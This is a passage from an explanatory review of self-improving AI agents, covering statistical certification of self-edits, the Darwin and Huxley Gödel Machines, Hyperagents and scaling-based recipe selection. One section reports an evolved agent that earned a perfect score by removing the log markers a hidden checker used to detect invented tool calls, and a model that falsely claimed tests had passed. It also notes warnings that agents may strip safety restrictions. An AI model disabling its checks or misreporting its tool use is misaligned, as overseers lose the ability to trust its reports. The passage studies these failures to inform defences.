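Suppose the variant's true score is 0.02 higher, and the agent wants a 90% chance of adopting it. At the first attempt, α is 0.025, so the two square roots are 1.921 and 1.517. The square of their sum is 11.82. Multiplying this by 2/0.0004 = 5,000 shows that the agent needs about 59,100 paired tests.

| Attempt | Level | Tests for a gain of 0.02 | Tests for a gain of 0.01 |
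|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2.5% | 59,100 | 236,400 |
| 10th | 0.045% | 92,100 | 368,400 |
| 100th | 0.0005% | 125,600 | 502,500 |

The hundredth attempt has a level 5,050 times smaller than the first but needs only about twice as many tests, because the number of tests depends on the logarithm of the level. The size of the gain matters much more, since halving it quadruples the number of tests needed. The chain could split its 400 shops into 200 pairs and run one test per pair each day. Even if all the tests counted as independent, the first attempt would take nearly ten months and the hundredth 21 months.

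These numbers are enough, but often more than necessary, because the formula uses only the range of the scores. Suppose the tasks are pass-or-fail and the two versions get different results on only 10% of them. A test that takes this into account needs about 2,600 tasks at the first attempt and 8,000 at the hundredth, by the usual bell-curve approximation. An agent therefore needs far fewer tasks to test a small edit to itself than a large one, for the same reason that matching random draws helped the dispatch agent.

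The agent can also save tests by stopping early. But if it checks the margin above after every task and stops as soon as the variant passes, each check is another chance for a variant that is no better to pass by luck. Wu and colleagues use a betting scheme that lets the agent check after every task. The agent starts with an imaginary euro and bets a fixed fraction λ of its money on the variant at every task, so its money is multiplied by 1 + λX, where X is the difference in scores. If the variant is no better, the money doesn't grow on average, and the probability that it ever reaches 1/α euros is at most α. At the first attempt, α is 1/40, so the agent can adopt the variant as soon as it has 40 euros.

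### What the extra tests bought

Wu and colleagues tried this on a problem small enough that they could calculate every true gain. The task was to approximate the area under a curve with Simpson's rule, which divides the curve into intervals. Each version used between 8 and 64 intervals, and its score was the percentage of 36 areas it got right to within a set tolerance. In each of 40 rounds, the agent considered a different number of intervals and screened it on eight random tasks. Under one policy, the agent adopted any variant that did better in the screening. The other two policies followed the screening with a betting test on up to 1,024 tasks, one at the 5% level every time and the other with a total error budget of 5%. The results are averages over 2,000 simulated trajectories.

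| Tolerance | Policy | Trajectories with a non-improving change | Final score | Paired tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | Screening only | 76.5% | 75.8% | 320 |
| 0.001 | 5% per test | 0% | 77.7% | 2,634 |
| 0.001 | Error budget | 0% | 77.7% | 2,848 |
| 0.001 | Reject everything | 0% | 47.2% | 0 |
| 0.0001 | Screening only | 0% | 61.0% | 320 |
| 0.0001 | 5% per test | 0% | 61.0% | 859 |
| 0.0001 | Error budget | 0% | 61.0% | 1,021 |
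| 0.0001 | Reject everything | 0% | 33.3% | 0 |

At the looser tolerance, screening alone led to at least one harmful change in about three quarters of the trajectories, but it finished less than two points behind the careful policies, which needed eight to nine times as many tests. At the stricter tolerance, the careful policies did no better than screening alone. The error budget did no better than a plain 5% test at either tolerance and required more tests. Its advantage is a guarantee that holds for any number of attempts, which mattered little over 40 rounds on an easy problem.

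A second set of simulations shows that the guarantee can make an agent miss improvements. The error budget reduced the share of trajectories with a non-improving change from 3.4–4.0%, depending on the setting, to 0.2% or less. But nearly all the mistakes it prevented were changes that would not have affected the score. When the largest available gain was 0.10, the agent with the error budget adopted about 0.3 improvements per trajectory, compared with 1.3 for the agent that used a 5% test each time.

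Part of the shortfall came from the bet that Wu and colleagues chose. At the tenth attempt, with at most 512 observations, it had a 4.6% chance of detecting a gain of 0.10, but no test at the same significance level with that many observations could have had more than a 14.6% chance. An error budget therefore suits an agent for which a single bad change would do serious harm or be hard to reverse. An agent that can easily restore its incumbent may do better by limiting the proportion of its changes that are mistakes, a standard Wu and colleagues also mention.

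If the agent never lengthens its tests, the shrinking levels α_k can eventually stop it from adopting any more variants. Suppose each attempt consists of 20 comparisons that the variant either wins or loses. A variant that is no better than the incumbent wins all 20 with a probability of about one in a million. From the 229th attempt on, α_k is smaller than that, so even 20 straight wins are not enough. Wu and colleagues prove more generally that an agent adopts only finitely many variants if there is a fixed limit on how strong the evidence from each attempt can be. With 512 comparisons per attempt, it would take so many attempts before a perfect record was not enough that the problem has no practical effect.

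### Certifying a trained network or a way of training

Wu and colleagues also ran the procedure on a real neural network that sorts photographs into 100 categories. They first trained it for 90 epochs (passes through the training data). Then, in each of two rounds, they trained three copies of the incumbent for 20 more epochs at different learning rates, picked the copy that did best on development data, and tested it on 25,000 random draws from a separate pool of images.

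In the first round, the chosen copy was right where the incumbent was wrong on 3,941 draws, and the reverse happened on 954, so the copy passed the test and became the new incumbent. In the second round, the chosen copy had led by 0.43 percentage points on the development data, but the same two counts on the test were 401 and 405, so the incumbent stayed. On images held out until the end, the first change raised accuracy from 65.4% to 77.4%, and the rejected copy would have added another 0.04 percentage points.

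This certificate applies to one trained network, or checkpoint. It does not establish that the learning rate used to train the network is better, because another run with the same settings would produce a different network. Wu and colleagues insist on this distinction between certifying a network and certifying the procedure that trained it. To learn whether a different way of learning would serve it better, an agent has to certify the training procedure, which means treating a pair of complete training runs as one observation, with fresh random events in each pair.

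Testing the photograph network on 25,000 draws took about half a minute, so 59,100 draws would take little more than a minute. But training it for 90 epochs took an hour and three quarters, so 59,100 pairs of training runs would take more than 23 years on the same graphics card.

An agent needs fewer runs if it assumes more. If the differences between paired runs follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of two percentage points, about 13 pairs are enough to detect a gain of two points. But 13 pairs can't show that the assumption holds. Sharma's simulated government suggests that it sometimes fails, because the government settled into one of a few distinct tax regimes depending on the seed. Without such an assumption, small samples are nearly useless. In an earlier experiment on another set of images, a new procedure did 2.2 points better on average over 30 paired runs, yet one lower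 bound on its true gain was −66 points. Wu and colleagues don't count it as a certified improvement.

Even a certified training procedure has been shown to work only on runs of a fixed length with fixed data. For an agent that never stops learning, one paired observation would require two whole lifetimes, one with the current algorithm and one with the variant.

### Two stricter tests for language-model agents

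Two papers from 2026 develop such tests for agents that change their own harness (the prompts, tools and code around a fixed language model). *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) builds on Wu and colleagues' error budget. The agent runs the incumbent and the variant on the same tasks with matched random seeds. It then subtracts from the variant's measured gain an allowance for how much the change will alter the situations the agent meets, the effect that Perdomo and colleagues studied in lending.

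Sengupta acknowledges that the size of this allowance depends on a number the agent may not know. No one has proved that the guarantee still holds when an agent produces its own data and evaluator, which leaves failure possible but not certain. The test may also reject variants forever. Sengupta left the test out of the live coding experiments because it took too long, so the improvements in those experiments, such as solving 34 problems out of 52 instead of 29, are not evidence about the test.

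Sengupta's rule includes a tolerance, so it can accept a variant that may be slightly worse. Wu and colleagues warn that such losses can add up. If an agent makes 50 changes and each makes it half a point worse, it ends up 25 points worse, even though every change passed. They credit this concern to earlier research on updates to medical software, where the problem is called "bio-creep".

Cai and colleagues address another risk. An agent usually looks for changes that fix its failures, and such a change may break things that used to work. Let Z be the share of tasks on which the agent fails, L the amount that better results on those tasks add to its overall score, and D the average size of the change, up or down, on the tasks at which it used to succeed. In the worst case, every one of those changes is a loss, so

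overall gain ≥ L − (1 − Z) · D.

Suppose an agent fails on 20% of its tasks and a variant solves a quarter of those, which adds 0.05 to the average score. If scores on the other 80% of tasks change by 0.03 on average, the overall gain is at least 0.05 − 0.8 × 0.03 = 0.026, which is the gain if all of those changes are losses.

A rule that always assumes the worst case eventually blocks all progress. Suppose it assumes D could be as large as 0.05 and therefore requires L to exceed (1 − Z) × 0.05. An agent that fails on 4% of its tasks can gain at most 0.04 by fixing them, but the rule requires more than 0.048, so it would reject even a variant that fixed every failure and broke nothing. Cai and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring each variant's actual losses. But they also prove that, in the worst case, the number of runs needed to confirm an improvement grows at least in inverse proportion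 to the improvement still possible.

They then tested how often validation rejects good variants. A language model proposed 288 changes to a harness for data-science problems, and the validation test used 48 tasks for each group of variants. Only two variants passed. On a separate set of tasks, with three runs of each, 95 of the 288 appeared to meet the same target. The confidence intervals were wide, so many of those 95 may have met it by chance. But a more careful analysis confirmed that one rejected variant had raised the overall score on those tasks by at least 5.6 percentage points. In the original validation, its estimated L was 0.146, above the target of 0.05, but 48 tasks were too few to rule out a value as low as 0.038.

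### When the set of candidates keeps growing

So far, the agent has tested each variant on fresh data. But data are often scarce, so an agent may use the same examples to learn, compare variants, and decide what kinds of variant to consider next. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) proves when such an agent loses the standard guarantee that it can learn.

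Suppose the milk program predicts from the day's temperature whether the milk will sell out. It uses the sign of a polynomial, and raises the degree whenever a higher one fits its records better. A polynomial of degree 19 can match any pattern of yes and no on 20 days with different temperatures, even one produced by tossing a coin. So once the program reaches degree 19, a perfect fit to 20 days is no evidence about the 21st, although every increase in the degree looked like an improvement.

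The VC dimension measures this flexibility as the largest number of examples for which a set of predictors can match every possible pattern of answers. For polynomials of degree d in one variable, it is d + 1. Wang and colleagues treat all the predictors that an agent could ever reach through its own changes as one set. They call this set learnable if, for any desired accuracy and confidence, some number of examples is enough whatever the true distribution of the data. They prove that the set is learnable if and only if its VC dimension is finite.

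Both halves of the proof use classical results. If the VC dimension is at most K, m examples give estimates for all the predictors at once, with errors of roughly √(K/m). If the VC dimension is infinite, then for any m there are 2m situations on which the predictors can produce every pattern of answers. If coin tosses decide the right answers, an agent that has seen m examples knows nothing about the remaining situations, which make up at least half of the total, and it will get about half of those wrong.

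The limit has to apply to the whole set of predictors the agent could reach, because an agent that considers one predictor at a time may still choose from an unlimited set over its life. Wang and colleagues therefore propose that the agent fix a large but limited set in advance and reject any change that leads outside it. A variant must also beat the current predictor on validation data by a margin that covers the estimation error for the whole set, plus a minimum gain τ. Under these conditions, the agent can keep reusing the same validation data and will make only a limited number of changes. For example, if it starts with an error rate of 30%, the best predictor in the set has an error rate of 10%, and τ is two percentage points, it can make at most 10 changes.

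This theorem is consistent with Wu and colleagues' result. Once an agent has frozen a variant, it can use fresh data to tell whether the variant beats the incumbent, however large the set the variant came from. But if that set is unlimited, no fixed amount of data guarantees that the agent will find a predictor nearly as good as the best one in the set.

The theorem concerns the worst possible distribution, so it doesn't show that an agent with an unlimited set will fail. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that large neural networks often do far better than such bounds suggest. The theorem also assumes that the data come from one fixed distribution. Changing only how the agent searches a fixed set, such as its step size, doesn't enlarge the set. Even then, an agent that tries many ways of learning on the same few examples can pick one that suits only those examples.

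### Changing the evaluator

All these methods keep one part of the agent fixed. Wu and colleagues require that no variant can alter the score, the test data, the test itself or the record of the error budget. If the milk program could edit its own evaluator, the easiest way to pass would be to install one that gives every variant full marks.

Developers take the same precaution for practical reasons. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) warns that an agent may remove safety restrictions written into its harness, or get the answers directly during evaluation instead of doing the task. The system it describes keeps all its safeguards in parts that the agent can't modify.

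But the evaluator is also part of the agent's algorithm. Suppose the milk program judges variants by a month's profit but could instead judge them by how many customers return. The two evaluators may favour different variants. More tests will measure both scores more precisely but won't show which one to use. Wang and colleagues describe a similar regress. If the agent may change the rule for approving changes, that change needs approval too. They suggest making the rule unchangeable, having someone outside the agent enforce it, or requiring every new rule to preserve the same limit on the reachable set, but they don't claim to have solved the problem.

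An agent can use its old standard to judge a new one. Schmidhuber allows a Gödel machine to change even its utility function, provided it can prove that the change is better according to the old function. An agent that relies on statistical evidence instead of proof can treat its evaluator as one more thing to vary. If the owner wants profit over ten years, the program could let one copy select variants by monthly profit and another by returning customers, then compare the ten-year profits. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) describes a system with a simpler rule of this kind, which permits edits to the local evaluator only when its results diverge from the real-world evaluator's.

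This works for every part of the evaluator that serves a further purpose, including the number of tests, the error budget and any short-term measure of success. It can't justify the final standard, here the owner's wish for profit over ten years, because someone must decide what counts as earnings before asking what another algorithm would have earned. This limit matters little for the milk program, since the owner can decide that without an experiment.

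Comparing two evaluators is difficult in practice because the program has to let each one select variants for long enough to affect the final result, and this yields only one paired observation. In the shops, each observation would take ten years. A simulator could produce one faster, but its reliability would depend on the simulator's accuracy.

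## Agents that rewrite their own code and test the results

A coding agent is a program that uses a language model to read, write and run code. Its harness, the code around the model, is something it can copy, edit and test on programming tasks. Developers run these tests in sealed environments that they can reset, so two versions can face the same tasks from the same starting point. The milk program could not compare versions this way in its shop. Coding agents are therefore a favorable test of whether self-copying can guide changes to an algorithm.

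### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, keep Schmidhuber's idea of a program that rewrites itself but replace his proofs with benchmark scores. Their first agent had one tool for running commands and one for editing files, which could only overwrite a whole file at a time. This agent was the first entry in an archive. The system then produced 80 new agents by repeating these steps:

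1. It picks a parent from the archive at random, favouring agents that score well and have few children.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the log of a task the parent failed and proposes one general improvement. The parent then makes this change in a copy of its own code.
3. The new agent attempts 10 tasks. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports, it attempts 50 more if it can still edit code. If it then solves over 40% and ranks in the top two, it attempts another 140.
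4. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

The weight of each possible parent is

w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) · 1/(1 + n),

where α is the share of tasks it solves and n is the number of its working children. An agent that solves half its tasks and has nine working children has a weight of 0.05. An agent that solves a fifth and has no children has almost the same weight, 0.047, so weak agents get their turn once the strong ones have had many children.

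The best agent from the SWE-bench run shows why keeping weaker variants can help. Two of its ancestors, from iterations 4 and 56, scored lower than their own parents. A rule that adopts only proven improvements would have rejected both. One or both of these lower scores may have been bad luck, since an agent that solves 40% of tasks on average has a standard error of about six percentage points when tested on 60 tasks. Keeping weaker variants lets the search build on agents that were only unlucky, as well as on agents that were worse than their parents but led to later improvements.

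The search changes only the harness. The language model's weights, the archive, the rule for choosing parents, the tests and the prompt used to get suggestions from o1 all stay fixed. The system therefore explores changes to only part of an agent's algorithm.

#### What the search achieved

The best agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of SWE-bench, compared with 20% for the first agent. On Polyglot, a set of 225 programming exercises in several languages, the score rose from 14% to 38% for the 50 exercises that guided the search and from 14.2% to 30.7% for the full set. The gain was smaller on the full set, at 16.5 points rather than 24, as expected when a search picks the highest of many noisy scores. The SWE-bench scores also come from a subset of at most 200 tasks, so some of that gain may be luck too.

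The successful edits were ordinary engineering improvements. Some let the agents view part of a file and replace a single passage instead of rewriting the whole file. Others had the agents attempt a task several times and use a model to choose the best attempt.

Zhang and colleagues then removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered:

| Version of the system | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
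|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always edits the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The first agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, always edits the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Without the archive, the Polyglot score didn't improve. The third row suggests that agents that had improved at coding also made better edits. In the full system, 51.3% of new agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the first agent made every edit.

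Each version ran for the same number of iterations, but their costs differed. The full system's SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, while the versions in the last two rows cost about $10,000 each. Better agents tend to cost more to run. Zhang and colleagues argue that the extra cost is justified because the cheaper versions stop improving. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the gaps in the Polyglot column are probably not due to chance if the other versions vary about as much.

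Each of these comparisons took a separate run by an outside experimenter, because the search as a whole still has a single trajectory.

#### How far the gains carried over

When Zhang and colleagues put other models into the harness evolved on SWE-bench, those models solved more tasks than they had with the original harness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 59.5% instead of 19.0%, and o3-mini solved 33.0% instead of 23.0%. Still, an edit that helps one model on one benchmark may not help elsewhere.

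The search on Polyglot used o3-mini to do the tasks, and the harness it produced barely helped other models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 32.0% to 33.3%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 35.6% to 36.8%. Zhang and colleagues count this as evidence that the improvements generalise, but each gain is only about three exercises out of 225. Much of the Polyglot improvement may have been specific to o3-mini.

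Transfer between benchmarks is stronger evidence. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, nearly as much as the agent evolved on Polyglot itself. Evolving on Polyglot raised the score on SWE-bench from 20.0% to 24.5%. An agent evolved only on Python exercises also did about as well in other languages as one evolved on all of them.

When o1 suggested an improvement, it had access to the failed task's hidden tests, so an edit could in principle have added the answers to the harness. Zhang and colleagues read the edits and found no sign of this, and stored answers to SWE-bench tasks wouldn't have helped on Polyglot.

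### A perfect score from deleting the markers

In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the system to fix a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When its context grew very long, the model sometimes wrote a tool call and a result as plain text without running the tool. In one log, it wrote that six tests had passed, although it had run none.

To detect this, the harness wrote markers into the log whenever a tool really ran. A model that imitated the log would copy the markers into its own text, where a checking program could find them. The agents couldn't see the checking program and were instructed not to change the markers. Each agent attempted three SWE-bench tasks. For each task, it could earn one point for a log without invented tool use, and then another if every call to the model used a tool, so the highest possible average was 2.

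Over 150 iterations, the search produced two promising agents. Agent 96 scored 1.67 without cheating. Its lineage had improved the records of tool use and tried several remedies, such as deleting tool results from the model's text when no tool had run. Agent 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after only two edits in its lineage, by removing the markers and recording tool calls in another format. The model could still invent tool results, but the checking program could no longer detect them because it looked for the markers.

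A system that selects agents by score alone would choose agent 114. Running it on 3,000 tasks instead of three would only confirm its perfect score. It would also pass the error budget from the last section, because its measured score was higher. Statistical tests protect against scores that are high by chance, but this score was wrong for a different reason.

Zhang and colleagues had hidden the checking program from the agents, and they report that agents gamed the score more often when they could see the program. But it relied on a log of tool calls that the agents' own code produced, so an agent could disable the check without changing the checking program. To prevent agents from tampering with an evaluator, developers have to protect everything it reads as well as its code. In this case, a separate program could have logged the tool calls.

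The edit looks like routine tidying. A comment in the new code says to use a "structured format instead of text markers". This doesn't show that the model meant to cheat, and the edit could have been selected without any such intent. If the search tries enough random edits and one happens to stop the evaluator from detecting what it checks for, selection by score will favour that edit. Zhang and colleagues discovered the problem by reading the code.

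### Judging an agent by its descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine assumes that an agent that solves more programming tasks will also be better at improving itself. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, found that an agent's own score predicts only weakly how good its descendants will be. They borrow the biologist Julian Huxley's term "clade" for an agent together with all its descendants, and define the agent's clade metaproductivity (CMP) as

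CMP(a) = E[max U(a′)],

where the maximum covers every agent a′ in the clade of *a* when the search ends, and U(a′) is the share of tasks that a′ solves. The expected value averages over the ways the rest of the search could go. CMP is therefore the score one can expect from the best agent in the lineage, if the system can identify it.

Nobody can observe CMP while the search is running, so Wang and colleagues estimate it by pooling the test results of an agent and all its descendants. Suppose agent A solves 5 of 10 tasks and its descendants solve 6 of 30, for a total of 11 of 40, or 27.5%. Agent B solves 3 of 10 and its descendants solve 14 of 30, for a total of 17 of 40, or 42.5%. The estimate favours B, although A itself scored higher.

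The researchers checked the estimate on finished searches by comparing each agent's predicted value with the score of its best descendant. They excluded the agent's own results and the branch containing the best descendant, so that the pooled estimate didn't include the result it was meant to predict. The weighted correlations give more weight to predictions based on more tests. SICA (an earlier self-editing agent) and the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) both use an agent's own score.

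| Predictor | SWE-bench, weighted | SWE-bench, unweighted | Polyglot, weighted | Polyglot, unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own score (SICA) | 0.444 | 0.444 | 0.274 | 0.274 |
| Own score (DGM) | 0.285 | 0.406 | 0.383 | 0.357 |
| Pooled clade score | 0.778 | 0.512 | 0.626 | 0.873 |

The pooled score did better in every column, but part of its advantage probably comes from having more data. If agents' true scores had a standard deviation of five points, a score from 60 tasks would correlate at only about 0.62 with the true score. An agent's own score would then predict its descendants poorly even if true coding skill predicted them perfectly. The systems also give favoured lineages more children, and the best of many children tends to score higher than the best of a few. The low correlations show that an agent's measured score is a poor guide to how its descendants will do, but they don't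 show how much of the problem is noise.

#### How the search uses the estimate

The Huxley-Gödel Machine chooses which agent to edit by Thompson sampling. For each agent, it draws a random number from the distribution

Beta(τ(1 + S), τ(1 + F)),

where S and F are the clade's total successes and failures, and it edits the agent with the highest draw. The distribution is centred near the clade's success rate and gets narrower as results accumulate. The factor τ is the total budget divided by the remaining budget, so it starts at 1 and grows.

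In the example above, A has a higher draw than B about 8% of the time at the start of the search. With the same results and half the budget left, that falls to about 2.5%. The search therefore tries unpromising lineages more often early on and concentrates on the best ones towards the end.

The system also decides separately whether to create a new agent or test an existing one on one more task. It creates an agent when the number of tests so far, raised to the power 0.6, is at least the number of agents, so after 800 tests it has about 55 agents. It chooses which agent to test by a similar random draw based only on each agent's own results. An agent that fails its first nine tasks soon stops being chosen for tests, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine would finish testing it on the whole batch.

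#### Results and a partial replication

Wang and colleagues gave the Huxley-Gödel Machine, the Darwin Gödel Machine and SICA the same first agent, the same language models and 800 tests each. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, the first agent scored 40%. The Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 56.7%, the Darwin Gödel Machine 53.3% and SICA 50%, although SICA ran into repeated errors after 360 tests. On Polyglot, the first agent scored 20.3%. The Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 30.5%, the Darwin Gödel Machine 27.1% and SICA 25.4%.

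The Huxley-Gödel Machine's lead over the Darwin Gödel Machine is about two tasks in 60 on each benchmark, which could easily be luck. The difference in computing time is clearer. The Huxley-Gödel Machine used 517 CPU-hours to the Darwin Gödel Machine's 1,231 on SWE-bench, and 347 to its 2,385 on Polyglot, partly because the Huxley-Gödel Machine can run many edits and tests at once.

The comparison is also a partial replication of the Darwin Gödel Machine by another research group using different models. Its agents improved again, but by 13.3 and 6.8 points, compared with 30 and 24 in the original experiments. The new experiment had a different budget and a stronger starting agent, so the smaller gains don't contradict the original results. The replication wasn't fully independent, since Wang and colleagues built on the released code and discussed it with its developers.

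In a larger search with 8,000 tests, the score on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks rose from 53.2% to 61.4%. On 207 tasks from the related SWE-bench Lite that the search hadn't used, the new agent solved 40.1% and the first agent 34.8%, so about two thirds of the gain carried over to unseen tasks. SWE-agent, a leading harness designed by people, solved 39.6% with the same model, one task fewer than the new agent.

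#### What a flawed benchmark does to these gains

SWE-bench Verified has since lost much of its credibility. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* covers an audit that OpenAI released in February 2026. OpenAI found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. It also examined 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of them, or about 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that reject correct solutions. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September 2026.

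These faults distort the absolute scores more than the comparisons between versions of an agent. A test that rejects every correct solution lowers both versions' scores. Memorised solutions alone can't explain the rise from 20% to 50%, because both versions used the same model with the same training.

But a better harness might help a model use solutions it remembers, for example by letting it try several times. That part of the gain would disappear on new problems. The SWE-bench scores don't measure how large it is, so the 30-point rise is weak evidence of how much the harness would help with a bug that no model has seen. The improvements on Polyglot and on SWE-bench Lite tasks left out of the search suggest that some of the gain doesn't depend on remembered solutions, although the model may still have seen those tasks in training.

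Wang and colleagues also tested their agent on SWE-bench-Live, a newer benchmark, where it solved 27.0% of tasks, compared with 24.7% for the previous leader. The agent is therefore competitive on more recent problems, but measuring how much the search improved it would require a comparison with the first agent.

### An algorithm's worth includes what it leads to

Suppose agent A solves 50% of tasks, and each generation of its descendants solves one percentage point more than the last. Agent B solves 46%, but each of its generations adds two points. A scores four points higher in a test of the two copies, however long the test runs. After four generations the lineages are level, and after ten, B's lineage leads by six points.

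If the budget allows only three more generations, A is still the better choice. The value of a self-modifying agent therefore depends on how long it will keep changing as well as on what it can do now. The variant of the milk program that deleted its sales records was an extreme case, since it placed better orders but left later versions nothing to learn from.

The clade estimate reflects an agent's later versions only after the system has produced and tested them. A new agent has no descendants yet, so its estimate is just its own score.

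Wang and colleagues prove that a system with access to every agent's true CMP could make the same choices as a Gödel machine. Their theorem assumes that each edit uses one unit of a known budget, that searching for proofs uses none of it, and that only the final agent's score counts. It also assumes that an agent's expected result on a task doesn't depend on when the agent is tested or what happened before.

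The last two assumptions make the search a case of selection in Demski's sense, so the search isn't limited to a single trajectory. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to an agent that has to keep a shop profitable while it experiments on itself.

### Letting the improvement procedure change

Neither system changes how an agent receives suggestions for improving itself. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the Huxley-Gödel Machine's search but bases each edit on better evidence. An agent can compare its own logs on two tasks, or compare its log with that of an agent from another lineage on the same task, instead of reading the log of only one failure. If a task depends on five parts of the harness, a failure could come from any of them, and another agent's successful attempt helps narrow down which one.

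Liu and colleagues report a rise from 50.8% to 93.3% on Polyglot with a small open Qwen model. The method also did better in their computer simulations, but they built in the assumption that comparative edits have an advantage. The simulations show that better-informed edits speed up the search, but they don't test whether comparing logs makes edits better informed.

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that can change their own improvement procedure. A hyperagent is a single program with one part that solves tasks and another that edits the whole program, including the editing part. This matters most outside coding, because getting better at a task like writing poetry doesn't make an agent better at editing its own code.

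They tested the system on predicting which research papers a conference would accept and on designing reward functions for a simulated robot. The figures are medians over five runs:

| System | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed editing part | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| DGM | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DGM adapted by hand to each task | 0.590 | 0.348 |

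The first agent scored zero on papers because it answered in the wrong format, so part of the improvement was learning the format. Hyperagents did significantly better than the version with a fixed editing part, but their lead over the hand-adapted system was not statistically significant. Letting agents change the editing part therefore seems to have replaced some human engineering, but it did not clearly improve on it.

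Zhang, Zhao and colleagues also directly measured an agent's ability to produce better agents. They froze the editing part, gave it 50 iterations to improve a program for a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems, and recorded the gain in the test score. The median gain with the original editing part was zero. Editing parts that had evolved on tasks involving papers and robots achieved substantial gains, although they had never worked on mathematics. A further test showed that nearly all of this benefit came from the editing part rather than the task-solving code transferred with it.

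This comes much closer than a single benchmark score to measuring what an algorithm leads to, but each observation takes a search of 50 iterations. It also holds the editing part fixed, so it leaves out any improvements that part would have made to itself. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues say their results don't establish self-accelerating or unlimited improvement. The language models, tasks and evaluation stayed fixed, and so did the method for choosing parents in the main experiments.

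Other systems change different parts of the process. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while it works on a task. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) describes Dream-RSI, which keeps the coding agent fixed and improves the policy that guides exploration. It tests new policies in simulations that replay the records of earlier searches, which should take far less computation than running each search again. But these records, like the milk program's sales records, don't show the results of untried choices, such as editing a different parent.

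## AI systems that run their own training experiments

The agents in the last section rewrote the code around a language model but left its weights unchanged, so the model kept most of what it had learned. Other AI systems run training experiments, which compare ways of learning. A training run uses one set of code, data and settings from start to finish, so it covers a model's whole course of learning under one algorithm. It produces a model that anyone with access can test.

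A researcher who trains networks to recognise photographs can start ten of them from the same weights, show them the same photographs in the same order, and vary only the rule that updates the weights. The milk program could never make this comparison in its shop. The photographs don't respond to what a network learns, so she can reset the environment as completely as she resets the network, and every recipe starts from the same w in the earlier notation. Unlike an edited variant, no network inherits experience that another recipe collected. If she repeats the experiment with new seeds, she also learns how much of the difference was due to chance.

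An AI system can test many training recipes only if each run takes little time and compute. It therefore usually trains models much smaller than the target model, and scores them on benchmarks instead of waiting to see how well they serve people. Either substitution can rank the recipes in the wrong order.

### Changing the recipe during a run

Population-based training, which Max Jaderberg and colleagues at DeepMind introduced in 2017, compares settings during training. A group of networks trains in parallel with different settings, such as step size. At intervals, a poorly performing network copies the weights and settings of a better one, changes the settings slightly, and continues training. This method spends little computing time on bad settings and can adjust if the best settings change during training.

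The drawback is that no setting is tested over a full training run. Each is judged only on the time until the next check, starting from weights that other settings produced. Suppose two networks both misclassify 30% of photographs. With small steps, the error falls to 25% within an hour but only to 22% after ten hours. With large steps, it is still 28% after an hour, because the weights keep jumping around a good solution without settling, but nine hours of large steps followed by one of small steps would reduce it to 18%. At a check after one hour, the network using large steps has the higher error, so it copies the other network, even though it would have done better by the tenth hour. The variant that kept customers loyal but looked unprofitable for three years had the same problem.

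### Small runs in place of large ones

A company's largest training run uses so much computing power that the company will rarely repeat it with another recipe. It therefore sees the full-size result only for the recipe it chose, which is another instance of the single-trajectory limit. It chooses that recipe by comparing recipes on small models and extrapolating the results to full size.

Researchers often summarise a recipe by a scaling curve, which relates the computing power C of a run to the model's loss, a measure of its prediction errors. A common form is

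L(C) = E + K · C^(−α),

where E is the loss that no amount of computing removes, K sets how much removable loss there is at C = 1, and α sets how fast it shrinks. Take two recipes with E = 1.5, and measure C in multiples of the smallest run. Recipe A has K = 2.0 and α = 0.10. Recipe B starts out worse, with K = 2.4, but improves faster, with α = 0.12.

| Computing power | Loss, recipe A | Loss, recipe B |
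|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.500 | 3.900 |
| 100 | 2.762 | 2.881 |
| 10,000 | 2.296 | 2.295 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.002 | 1.957 |

The curves cross at about 9,100. A researcher who compares the recipes at 100 will choose A, and repeating the comparison with more seeds will only make her more certain. If the company then trains its largest model at 1,000,000 with recipe A, it will need about 2.6 times as much computing power to match B's result.

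She could instead fit a curve to runs of different sizes. Suppose she knows E, runs each recipe once at 1 and once at 100, and extends the trend to 1,000,000. If luck changes the removable part of each loss by about 1%, she picks the wrong recipe about 3% of the time. At 2%, this rises to about 18%, because the extrapolation multiplies the errors in the small runs. She also assumes the formula holds at a size where nobody has tried either recipe. A large run can become unstable or exhaust its fresh data even if no small run did.

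Whether a small training run ranks recipes correctly depends on what the recipes change. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found that transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, improve faster with scale than the older LSTM networks. Many other innovations had little effect on how fast models improve with scale, so a small run should correctly rank recipes that differ in those innovations.

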